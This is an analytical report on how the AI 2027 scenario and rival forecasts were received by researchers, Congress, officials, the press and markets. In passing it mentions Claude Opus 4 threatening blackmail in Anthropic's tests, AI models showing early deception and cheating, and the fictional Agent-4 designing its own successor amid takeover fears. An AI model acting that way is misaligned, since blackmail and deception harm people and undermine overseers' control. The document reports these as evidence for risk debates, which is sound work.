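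### The two bets

The changing dates have also changed whether the authors should expect to win their $100 bet with Diego Basch, who doubts that AI will be a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Guillermo Rauch, a software executive, will judge the bet. In January 2026, the authors should have expected to lose, because Kokotajlo's median for the similar automated-coder milestone was late 2029. By November they should have expected to win comfortably, since a superhuman researcher would also be a superhuman coder.

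Jan Kulveit has bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. He gets $100 if he wins and pays $800 if he loses. The judges, who may include the AI governance researcher Daniel Eth, will decide in April 2028. When Kokotajlo and colleagues announced the bet, one of them thought the team was basically giving Kulveit the money, even at those odds.

The published terms include no method for comparing the two stories. Spicer's method could be used for both, but it gives more credit for difficult predictions, so the judges would have to decide how difficult it was in 2025 to predict 2026. They would also have to choose whether to count correct details or judge which story got the main events right. If an intelligence explosion happens in 2027 but China never pools its chips, *AI 2027* could lose on the count of details but win on the main events.

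### From a good start to a takeoff

Kokotajlo's record should make people more willing to listen to him, but it supports his forecast of the takeoff less than his forecasts of the years before it. He told Collier that the success of his 2021 essay should raise her opinion of his forecasts, but only up to a point. The essay covered the progression from text predictors to chatbots, written reasoning and agents. *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead but includes more changes in the technology, such as large organisations of AIs, models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and the intelligence explosion.

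Someone who expects a slow takeoff could have made nearly all the same predictions for 2025. Suppose a reader gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance, and thinks that a good score for 2025 is 60% likely if one is coming and 50% likely if it isn't. After seeing the good score, the reader should raise the 20% to only

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

METR's estimate is more relevant because it concerns the feedback that is supposed to drive the takeoff. If a reader thinks such a result is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if one isn't, the same calculation raises a 20% probability of a fast takeoff to 43%. The 20% and the ratio of three are invented, and someone who doubts the estimate would use a smaller ratio.

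In the story, that feedback raises the speed-up of AI research from fourfold to 25-fold in five months. If the real increase took five years, Kokotajlo could be right about when AI automates coding and still be badly wrong about the speed of the takeoff.

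## How AI researchers received the scenarios

Researchers began arguing about *AI 2027* long before anyone could check its predictions against events. They disagreed about whether a detailed story is a sensible way to forecast, and whether progress inside a laboratory could transform the world as quickly as *AI 2027* predicts.

### A story to argue with

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a story because they find most claims about the future too vague to dispute. They say their task is impossible, like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But they point out that the American military still simulates a war over Taiwan, because working through a complete scenario raises questions that nobody had thought to ask.

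Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario for much the same reason, not for its dates. But in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he showed METR's finding that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every seven months, and said that extending the curve would bring AI to human level in about five years. He thus relies on the same trend as the timelines supplement, so his support is less independent than it looks. In early 2026 he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several of his concerns "were only theoretical until this year". AI models had since shown early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness.

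Some readers thought the scenario was too mild. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, called it "quite a masterpiece" but is even more worried about near-term AI than its authors, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Max Harms, who found the slowdown ending far too hopeful, also thinks events may take slightly longer than in the story. He expects a close race among several American companies, with China not clearly behind. The authors answered that an intelligence explosion would turn even a lead of a few months into a large gap in ability. Their answer depends on the takeoff being as fast as they expect.

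### Marcus's case against it

Marcus calls *AI 2027* fiction partly because it depends on a long series of unlikely events, and he thinks serious forecasters would have estimated the chance of each. He illustrates this with eight independent events, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening is 0.05^8, or about one in 26 billion. He concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid than to see tame, human-like creatures replace humanity within a decade, as they do in the race ending.

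This calculation proves much less than it seems to. The events aren't independent, because each AI in the story helps to build the next. If each event had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of them all happening would be one in 256. People could also lose control of AI in many other ways, so the chance of this exact story is only a lower limit on the chance of losing control. The authors never claimed that the whole story was likely. They published probabilities for the milestones in AI research. Marcus praises the appendix on superhuman coding as thoughtful, but notes that it shows only that such a system could arrive in 2027. His criticism of the politics is stronger, because the authors used role-play for that part and had no model.

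Marcus also complains that AI 2027 never explains how anyone builds the increasingly capable agents, and that Agent-2 improves as if by magic. This is overstated, because the story does describe methods. OpenBrain filters large amounts of AI-written training data, pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and uses reinforcement learning to train the model on games, coding and research. But the story doesn't show that these methods would be enough. Marcus notes that AI-written data works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody can check an invented answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold, or what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. Developers of driverless cars had used artificial data for about a decade without solving their problem. This gap is the most damaging part of Marcus's critique,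 and Davies found the same one in the passage about Agent-3. Marcus adds that when the engineering gets vague, the story tends to move to a politician being briefed on the new system.

Marcus's other main argument is that AI companies have long missed their own deadlines. In 2012, people promised driverless cars for everyone by 2017, and in 2023 they promised that chatbots would stop making false statements within months. Marcus doubted that agents would be much help with AI research by the end of 2025, and expected them to remain unfinished demonstrations for years. He was mostly right about 2025, when AI was speeding up research much less than in the story. But by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, so he was wrong about how long the demonstration stage would last. He also expected the scenario to be too early by "years if not decades", whereas the authors' first grading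 implied a delay of about a year and a half.

### Numbers that look more certain than they are

Marcus considers the interactive graphs and citations part of the fiction because they make guesses look like science. In 2024, before *AI 2027* came out, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who work on AI evaluation at Princeton, made a related complaint about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The subtitle of their essay, as listed in their *At a glance*, is "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification".

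An exact number helps only if someone can check it. A YouTube host thought Kokotajlo and colleagues had underestimated how angry the public would be about AI that can hack on its own. They could answer with their prediction that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the country's most important problem. They noted that 1% had recently named climate change. Readers will be able to check the 4% against the results Gallup publishes.

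The charge of false precision is fair, however, for figures like the 250-fold speed-up of AI research, which extrapolates from eight friends' answers and which nobody can check until a takeoff is nearly over. It is also fair for the timelines program, which looked more rigorous than it was, as titotal's critique showed.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor happened to publish a rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the world about as much, but over decades. They think benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it, which gives society many chances to shape both (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*).

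*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote to a machine-learning conference, describes four stages: researchers improve AI models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations adapt. The last stage is the slowest. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove its machines through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric motor, which didn't work well. The big gains came when they realised they could send power anywhere in the building and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and the whole process took about 40 years. Narayanan thinks the equivalent for AI has barely begun, even in software.

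Better AI may have less effect than one would expect. In software engineering, for example, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made the coding instant and changed nothing else, Amdahl's law implies that the whole job would go only 1.5 times faster.

His team also found that over about two years, AI agents' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that scores 70% is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but usually isn't if it has a 30% chance of failing at any given task.

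Slow adoption can hold back the technology too. In slides from an earlier talk, Narayanan gives the example of driverless cars, which had to learn from real roads and took decades to develop. He argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman identifies this as the central difference between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In the scenario, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance in research to depend on earlier advances in the outside world.

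Narayanan and Kapoor's mechanism explains slow economic change better than it rules out a dangerous system in a laboratory. Narayanan gives the example of slow clinical trials, which would delay a superintelligence's cures, but OpenBrain doesn't need clinical trials to build an AI that is better at hacking or AI research. They accept that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can agree with one without the other.

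The need for outside funding could also slow a laboratory. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI companies need successful products to justify ever larger investments. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that private demonstrations would keep investors happy for the year or so that an intelligence explosion takes. They pointed out that the start-up Safe Superintelligence was worth $30 billion without having made a product. Their reply is plausible for a one-year takeoff, but if it lasted five years, OpenBrain would probably need many paying customers.

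Other writers think the comparison with electricity is misleading. According to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), AI is far more unknowable than earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true. That may be right, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A bigger difficulty is knowing what would prove them wrong. They don't write scenarios, and when the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. They also say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their account, because it concerns AI's effects and not its abilities. Their position is consistent, but it leaves few early results that could count against them. They concede that they are more likely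 to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop meant to identify strong disagreements about the near future. To everyone's surprise, the participants found none. Carlini then drafted a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which both groups revised until they could all sign it.

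Much of the article depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They expect that when AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another, and that research will speed up, but not dramatically. They agree that if someone built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the world would be far from normal.

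They think AI might outscore experts on nearly all the leading tests by 2027 or 2028, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and government monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion. The table shows where they disagree.

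| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Do high test scores mean AI can do the job? | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | People will still be better at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| How could strong AGI come about? | Rapidly, once AI fully automates AI research | Through feedback from real use, which limits the pace |
| When will AI stop making basic mistakes? | Probably within 10 years | Probably much later |
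| Can people control strong AGI without solving alignment? | They expect other controls to fail as AI becomes more superhuman | Other controls will help |

Both groups expect record test scores and embarrassing mistakes by travel-booking agents, so neither helps decide between the two accounts. The signatories promised to develop measurements that would, but didn't name any. The best candidate in their text is the speed of AI research. A dramatic acceleration while people still did essential parts of the work would contradict a claim they all signed. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled is at least weak evidence against that claim, though whether a doubling is dramatic is debatable.

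Everyone who signed the joint article also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but this agreement lasted only about a year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen only barely held that view, with median forecasts of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%, so at least some of its forecasters could no longer have signed that statement.

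### Does describing a race encourage one?

Marcus thinks *AI 2027* speeds up the AI race that its authors want to slow. In his view it is free marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money by persuading investors that AGI is close. He also thinks its plot about conflict between the United States and China plays on the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who will then give the fastest companies more money and power. He would prefer an international safety project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and complains that the authors never consider working with China. The story does include a treaty offer from China's leader, which the US president turns down.

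AI 2027 says in its introduction that the scenario is a prediction and not a recommendation. Kokotajlo told Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was trying to work out what would actually happen. Marcus doesn't doubt his motives. He calls the cause noble but objects to the effects, and a sincere forecast can still push people towards the future it describes. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also hoped to influence events, since they wanted to start a conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". Narayanan and Kapoor are more open about this, and describe their own account as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

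Nobody has measured the scenario's effect on fundraising or on officials. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already predicted AGI within five years, so it probably added little to their fundraising. An influence on officials is more plausible, because the scenario describes a named rival, a stolen model and a lead of a few months, and JD Vance is among its readers. In the race ending, winning the race gets almost everyone killed, but a reader who stops at the theft may mainly want more chips and better security.

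### Views that moved in 2026

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* that he had come to believe, in what he called a reluctant view, that he was living in the time when AI research "will be end-to-end automated" (Clark, 2026). According to The Decoder, he put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%.

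Anthropic benefits if investors believe this, although Clark also said he wasn't sure society was ready. His view supports the premise of *AI 2027* but not its later chapters, because he expects automated research to lead to a future that is nearly impossible to forecast.

Narayanan changed his position less. In 2025, he and Kapoor had written that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that their thesis would hold even if the field got there. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said their framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as self-improvement, and that he took the companies' plans seriously. He thought self-improvement might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a computer can measure both speed and efficiency. But he didn't expect it to produce humanlike creativity, superintelligence or sudden unemployment.

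He and Kapoor have also begun testing the claim they say they are most likely to be wrong about. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on computing and AI models. The papers' authors judged the results and rejected both.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they mostly added caveats and carried on.

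This supports Marcus's doubt that agents would soon contribute fundamentally new ideas, but two papers are a tiny sample. The judges knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the study, and recruited collaborators who don't all share it. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. Even if agents start to pass, Narayanan and Kapoor think shortages of computing power or real-world data could still slow progress. A pass would therefore bring them closer to *AI 2027* on automated research, but it wouldn't settle how fast a takeoff would be.

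## How policymakers, the press and markets received the scenarios

Researchers who disagreed with *AI 2027* usually explained why in public. Officials seldom explain their reactions, so a scenario's effect on them is harder to judge. They might read it, cite it in an argument, or change an opinion or decision because of it. A remark in an interview can show that an official has read a scenario. Showing that it changed their opinion also requires knowing what they thought before, and showing that it changed a decision requires some reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different.

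### JD Vance on a pause

On a *New York Times* podcast on 15 May 2025, Douthat asked Kokotajlo whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god" or whether their own creation would destroy them (Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Six days later the podcast carried an interview with Vance, who said he hadn't listened to the earlier episode but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" (Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). He didn't name the paper, but *AI 2027* is the obvious candidate.

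Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He said that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

One critic took the vice-president's reaction to *AI 2027* as proof that the scenario had failed. It was meant to warn people about unsafe AI, but the vice-president, its most powerful known reader, was worried about losing to China. The critic blamed the text, which has far more about the arms race than about safety. A defender answered that Washington has seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so getting the vice-president to treat a pause as conceivable was a success.

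Vance's answer can't be compared with what he would have said before reading *AI 2027*. The closest comparison is his speech in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, in which he said that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. "I don't know" is a softer answer, but Douthat had asked about AI that was already slipping out of control, which the speech didn't address. So the interview is good evidence that Vance read the scenario but weak evidence that it changed his mind. In the race ending, the same worry about China that he expressed leads OpenBrain's committee to keep using Agent-4. If he read that far, the scenario's answer to that worry doesn't seem to have persuaded him.

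### The House hearing of June 2025

A month later, members of Congress discussed many of the same ideas at a hearing on AI and China. No witness or member named *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* or any similar scenario, according to the transcript, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, illustrated rogue AI with a clip from *The Matrix*, which he called a nightmare scenario that should wake Congress up.

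The themes still overlap considerably. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group, said the United States was in two races. One was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage. He described the other, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time".

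Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked how the United States could use AI that does its own research while keeping China from getting the same ability. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Beall called an AI able to build its successors the red line where the danger starts. The AI they described resembles Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which designs its own successor.

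But the witnesses in Congress had other sources for these ideas. Anthropic had given the White House the same dates in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* appeared, and its chief executive had used the "country of geniuses" phrase in 2024. The blackmail example came from Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4, in which the model threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair. Beall attributed the belief in very early arrival to a "San Francisco consensus". *AI 2027* grew out of that consensus and added to it, so the testimony doesn't show whether the witnesses got the ideas from the scenario or from elsewhere.

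The hearing also suggests that officials take up such ideas selectively. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, and asked for stronger export controls, government testing of AI models and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies. Members mostly took up the part about winning. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably scared many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety might slow America down.

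There was some interest in agreements with China. Beall suggested a narrow dialogue if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, provided both sides could verify any agreement. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI. When he asked which rules should be non-negotiable, Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said the world was very far from that point. Members could agree that AI might be extremely dangerous without seeing this as a reason to slow down.

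### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The strongest claim of influence concerns *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the top recommendation in the Commission's annual report. Aschenbrenner had predicted a government-run AGI project, and some people in the AI safety community immediately blamed him for this, and themselves for having helped him.

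The timing and the resemblance make a connection plausible. The essay had also reached people close to power, including Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka, who shared it online. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run such a programme, says the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essay. But it also says that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing the idea for years, so a commissioner could have come across it without reading the essay.

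Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had put the proposal to his colleagues himself. He had argued that they should expect China to surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. He thought it critical for the United States to reach AGI first, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both relied on contracts with industry. He doesn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published excerpt, but that isn't strong evidence that Aschenbrenner didn't influence him, because Axios edited the interview for length and didn't ask him what he had read.

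The report also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and defines AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. Someone who had closely studied Aschenbrenner's essay, which is full of technical detail, would have been less likely to make the first mistake. But the commissioners who chose the recommendation may not have written those passages, so the mistake is only weak evidence that they hadn't studied the essay.

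Aschenbrenner probably made the proposal easier to suggest and to take seriously, but there is no direct evidence that he caused it. A commissioner's statement or an early draft crediting him would settle the matter. His essay mostly forecast that the government would step in during the later 2020s, once AI had become too powerful to leave to companies, whereas the Commission wanted Congress to set up a programme without waiting for that.

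The Commission can't spend money or pass laws, so even a proven influence on it would affect only its advice. In February 2025, when Kuiken gave his interview, Axios reported that Congress was mostly busy with the budget, although work on specific bills would probably pick up.

The Commission's evidence matters more than where it got the idea, because a race could be hard to stop. Reuters quoted another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). The Commission's nearly 800-page report gives no evidence for this claim and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), argues more generally that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power.

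China's published AI plan from 2017 aims for world leadership by 2030, but its target of an industry worth one trillion yuan (about $140 billion at late-2024 exchange rates) looks like ordinary industrial policy. China could have changed its private plans since then, but in the late 1950s American politicians justified a large arms build-up by pointing to a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. An American crash programme meant to win an AI race with China might give China's leaders a good reason to start racing.

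### Exercises for congressional staff

The AI Futures Project also tries to reach officials through its tabletop exercise, whose past players include congressional staffers. In the four-hour game, a staffer playing the president or the head of an AI company has to decide what to do about a stolen model and a system that may be misaligned, while other players push for different choices. Players who do nothing see what follows from that decision, whereas readers of a briefing paper can agree that the problem is serious and move on.

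Playing through a scenario seems more likely to change opinions than reading a report. Steven Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, wrote in the title of his account that the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk. But he was already interested in the subject, and staffers who give up an afternoon for the game may be unusually interested too. The organisers could find out more by asking staffers the same questions before the game, just afterwards and six months later, because a change that lasted six months would matter much more than one reported right after the game.

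The games reach few people. Thirty games with 14 players each would make 420 places, and researchers and journalists have taken some of them. The games could still matter, because few staffers work on AI bills and members of Congress rely heavily on those staffers. This reliance also makes the game's assumptions more important, since a staffer who has never studied AI may come away with a vivid sense of a race that the organisers wrote into the opening.

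### When 2027 became 2030

The press did a lot to make people associate the scenario with 2027. The headline on Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Anyone who knew the scenario from headlines like that would naturally think the forecasters had changed their story when they gave a later date.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and that he now gave people an estimate of around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, argued that if the authors called something *AI 2027* and thought six months later that it would be 2030, they should rename it. The authors replied that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely and that their median estimates were somewhat later, and they added a note saying this to the scenario's front page.

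The group released its new model at the end of December, and the press was still covering the revision in January 2026, when *The Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project answered that several articles had wrongly implied the authors were once confident about 2027. Some had also compared the old modal year with a new median. The group admitted this was an easy mistake, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

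Comparing a mode with a later median can suggest a delay when the forecast hasn't changed. In the invented forecast near the start of this account, the modal year is 2027 and the median is 2029, so a journalist who reported the mode in April and the median in November would find a two-year delay. In Kokotajlo's case, the change from 2027 to 2030 looks like a three-year delay. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, so about two of those years were a real change and one came from comparing different measures.

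"Retraction" is therefore the wrong word, since the authors still thought that superintelligence could come within a few years and that governments weren't ready. But the change to the forecast was more than a technicality, and Krishnan's complaint about the title was fair. The team knew before publication that Kokotajlo's median was past 2027, but kept the title. This saved them some rewriting, but they spent much of the following year explaining that 2027 was the mode of the forecast, not the median.

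Krishnan is an official who cited the scenario to argue against it. The revision probably didn't change his opinion either. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he had already called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had effectively been proved wrong. The later date gave him another reason for that view. By November 2026 the authors thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 after all. Officials who had dismissed the scenario because its date moved later would now have to take it more seriously by the same reasoning.

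### A scenario that reportedly moved share prices

The clearest case of a scenario affecting decisions comes from the stock market. In February 2026, James van Geelen and Alap Shah published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* through the financial research firm Citrini Research. They called it a thought exercise and a scenario, not a prediction. People viewed it millions of times within days, and it reportedly caused shares of major technology and financial companies to fall.

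The scenario doesn't depend on superintelligence, so it isn't a takeoff story in the sense of *AI 2027*. AI agents start doing work that people used to pay for because it was tedious, such as booking travel, preparing taxes and giving routine legal advice. Well-paid professionals lose their jobs and move into gig work, which lowers wages there too. Output keeps rising in the national accounts, but the gains go to the owners of AI and too few consumers have money to spend. The scenario's term for this is "ghost GDP". Software companies default on their loans, mortgages go bad, unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 38% from its peak.

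*The Economist* said the report got its economics wrong, and the *Financial Times* called its economics extreme and improbable. An unlikely scenario can still move prices, because investors care about small changes in the chance of a large loss. If the crash would take 38% off the value of an investor's shares, and reading the report makes the investor think it is three percentage points more likely, the shares should lose about 1.1% of their value:

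0.03 × 38% ≈ 1.1%

A 5% fall would require an increase of 13 percentage points, which is a lot for one thought exercise to produce. But traders can sell without believing the story if they expect others to sell, and that expectation is reasonable when the report is so widely read.

It is also hard to be sure that the report caused the fall, since prices move every day for many reasons. Economists usually estimate such effects by subtracting the change they would have expected anyway. Suppose a payments company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If they fall 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the unexplained part is

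−6% − (1.2 × −1%) = −4.8%

If companies named in the report had large unexplained falls in share price and similar companies it didn't name had none, that would be good evidence that the report caused the falls. This comparison could still miss part of the effect, because the report might have pulled down the whole market.

If the usual account is right, Citrini's scenario changed more decisions in a few days than *AI 2027* is known to have changed in a year. This is weak evidence about which forecast is better, because investors can act more easily than governments. An investor can sell shares in seconds without anyone else's agreement and buy them back the next week, while a government that wanted to act on *AI 2027* would have to pass laws, negotiate with a rival or restrain its most valuable companies. Markets are therefore likely to react to scenarios before governments do, even when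 the forecasts are poor.

### Congress and *AI 2040*

By the spring of 2026, some members of Congress sounded much more frightened, apparently because of a real product rather than a scenario. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable that April. Many participants worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had restricted to selected customers because it was so good at getting past security systems. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

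The article doesn't mention anyone citing a scenario, but Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, told a short one of his own, in which Congress fails to set rules and ten years later "the house is on fire". He probably didn't take his dates from *AI 2027*, which has a very different timescale.

Three months after the roundtable, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which proposes a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China. Axios' *First look* reported the launch and noted that Vance had read the group's earlier scenario. It described an administration that had only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, a deadlocked Congress and tensions with China. The story quoted two of the authors and no officials. Kokotajlo said it was still worth recommending what would actually be good, even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

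*AI 2040* has to meet a much harder test of influence than *AI 2027* did, because its plan depends on two governments making decisions they would otherwise avoid. A forecast like *AI 2027* can do some good if officials merely read it and start paying attention. An early sign of success for *AI 2040* would be public funding for the inspection technology the plan requires.

### Europe and China

European governments have taken up scenarios more formally, by commissioning their own. The most extreme future from Britain's Government Office for Science resembles the plot of *AI 2027*, but the Office didn't get the idea of using scenarios from it, having published its first set two years before *AI 2027* came out.

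The OECD's paper contains a more specific match, since its fastest scenario shortens each doubling time by 10%, as the *AI 2027* timelines supplement does. A shared number is better evidence of borrowing than a shared theme, though two teams might choose a round figure like 10% separately. Officials can use either the British or the OECD scenarios without believing in a fast takeoff.

Senior officials in Germany, France and the Netherlands role-played an AI crisis using the *International AI Safety Report*. Any change in their views would therefore be evidence for the effect of role-play in general, not of *AI 2027*.

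There is much less evidence of how the scenarios were received in China, where leaders don't publicly discuss what they read. Chinese investors reportedly reacted little to the Citrini report while American shares were falling. This may have had more to do with the companies they own than with their view of AI, because the report was about American software firms, mortgages and lenders. Chinese officials may well have read *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, which are free online. The American commission's call for a race would matter more to them, since it came from a body that advises Congress.
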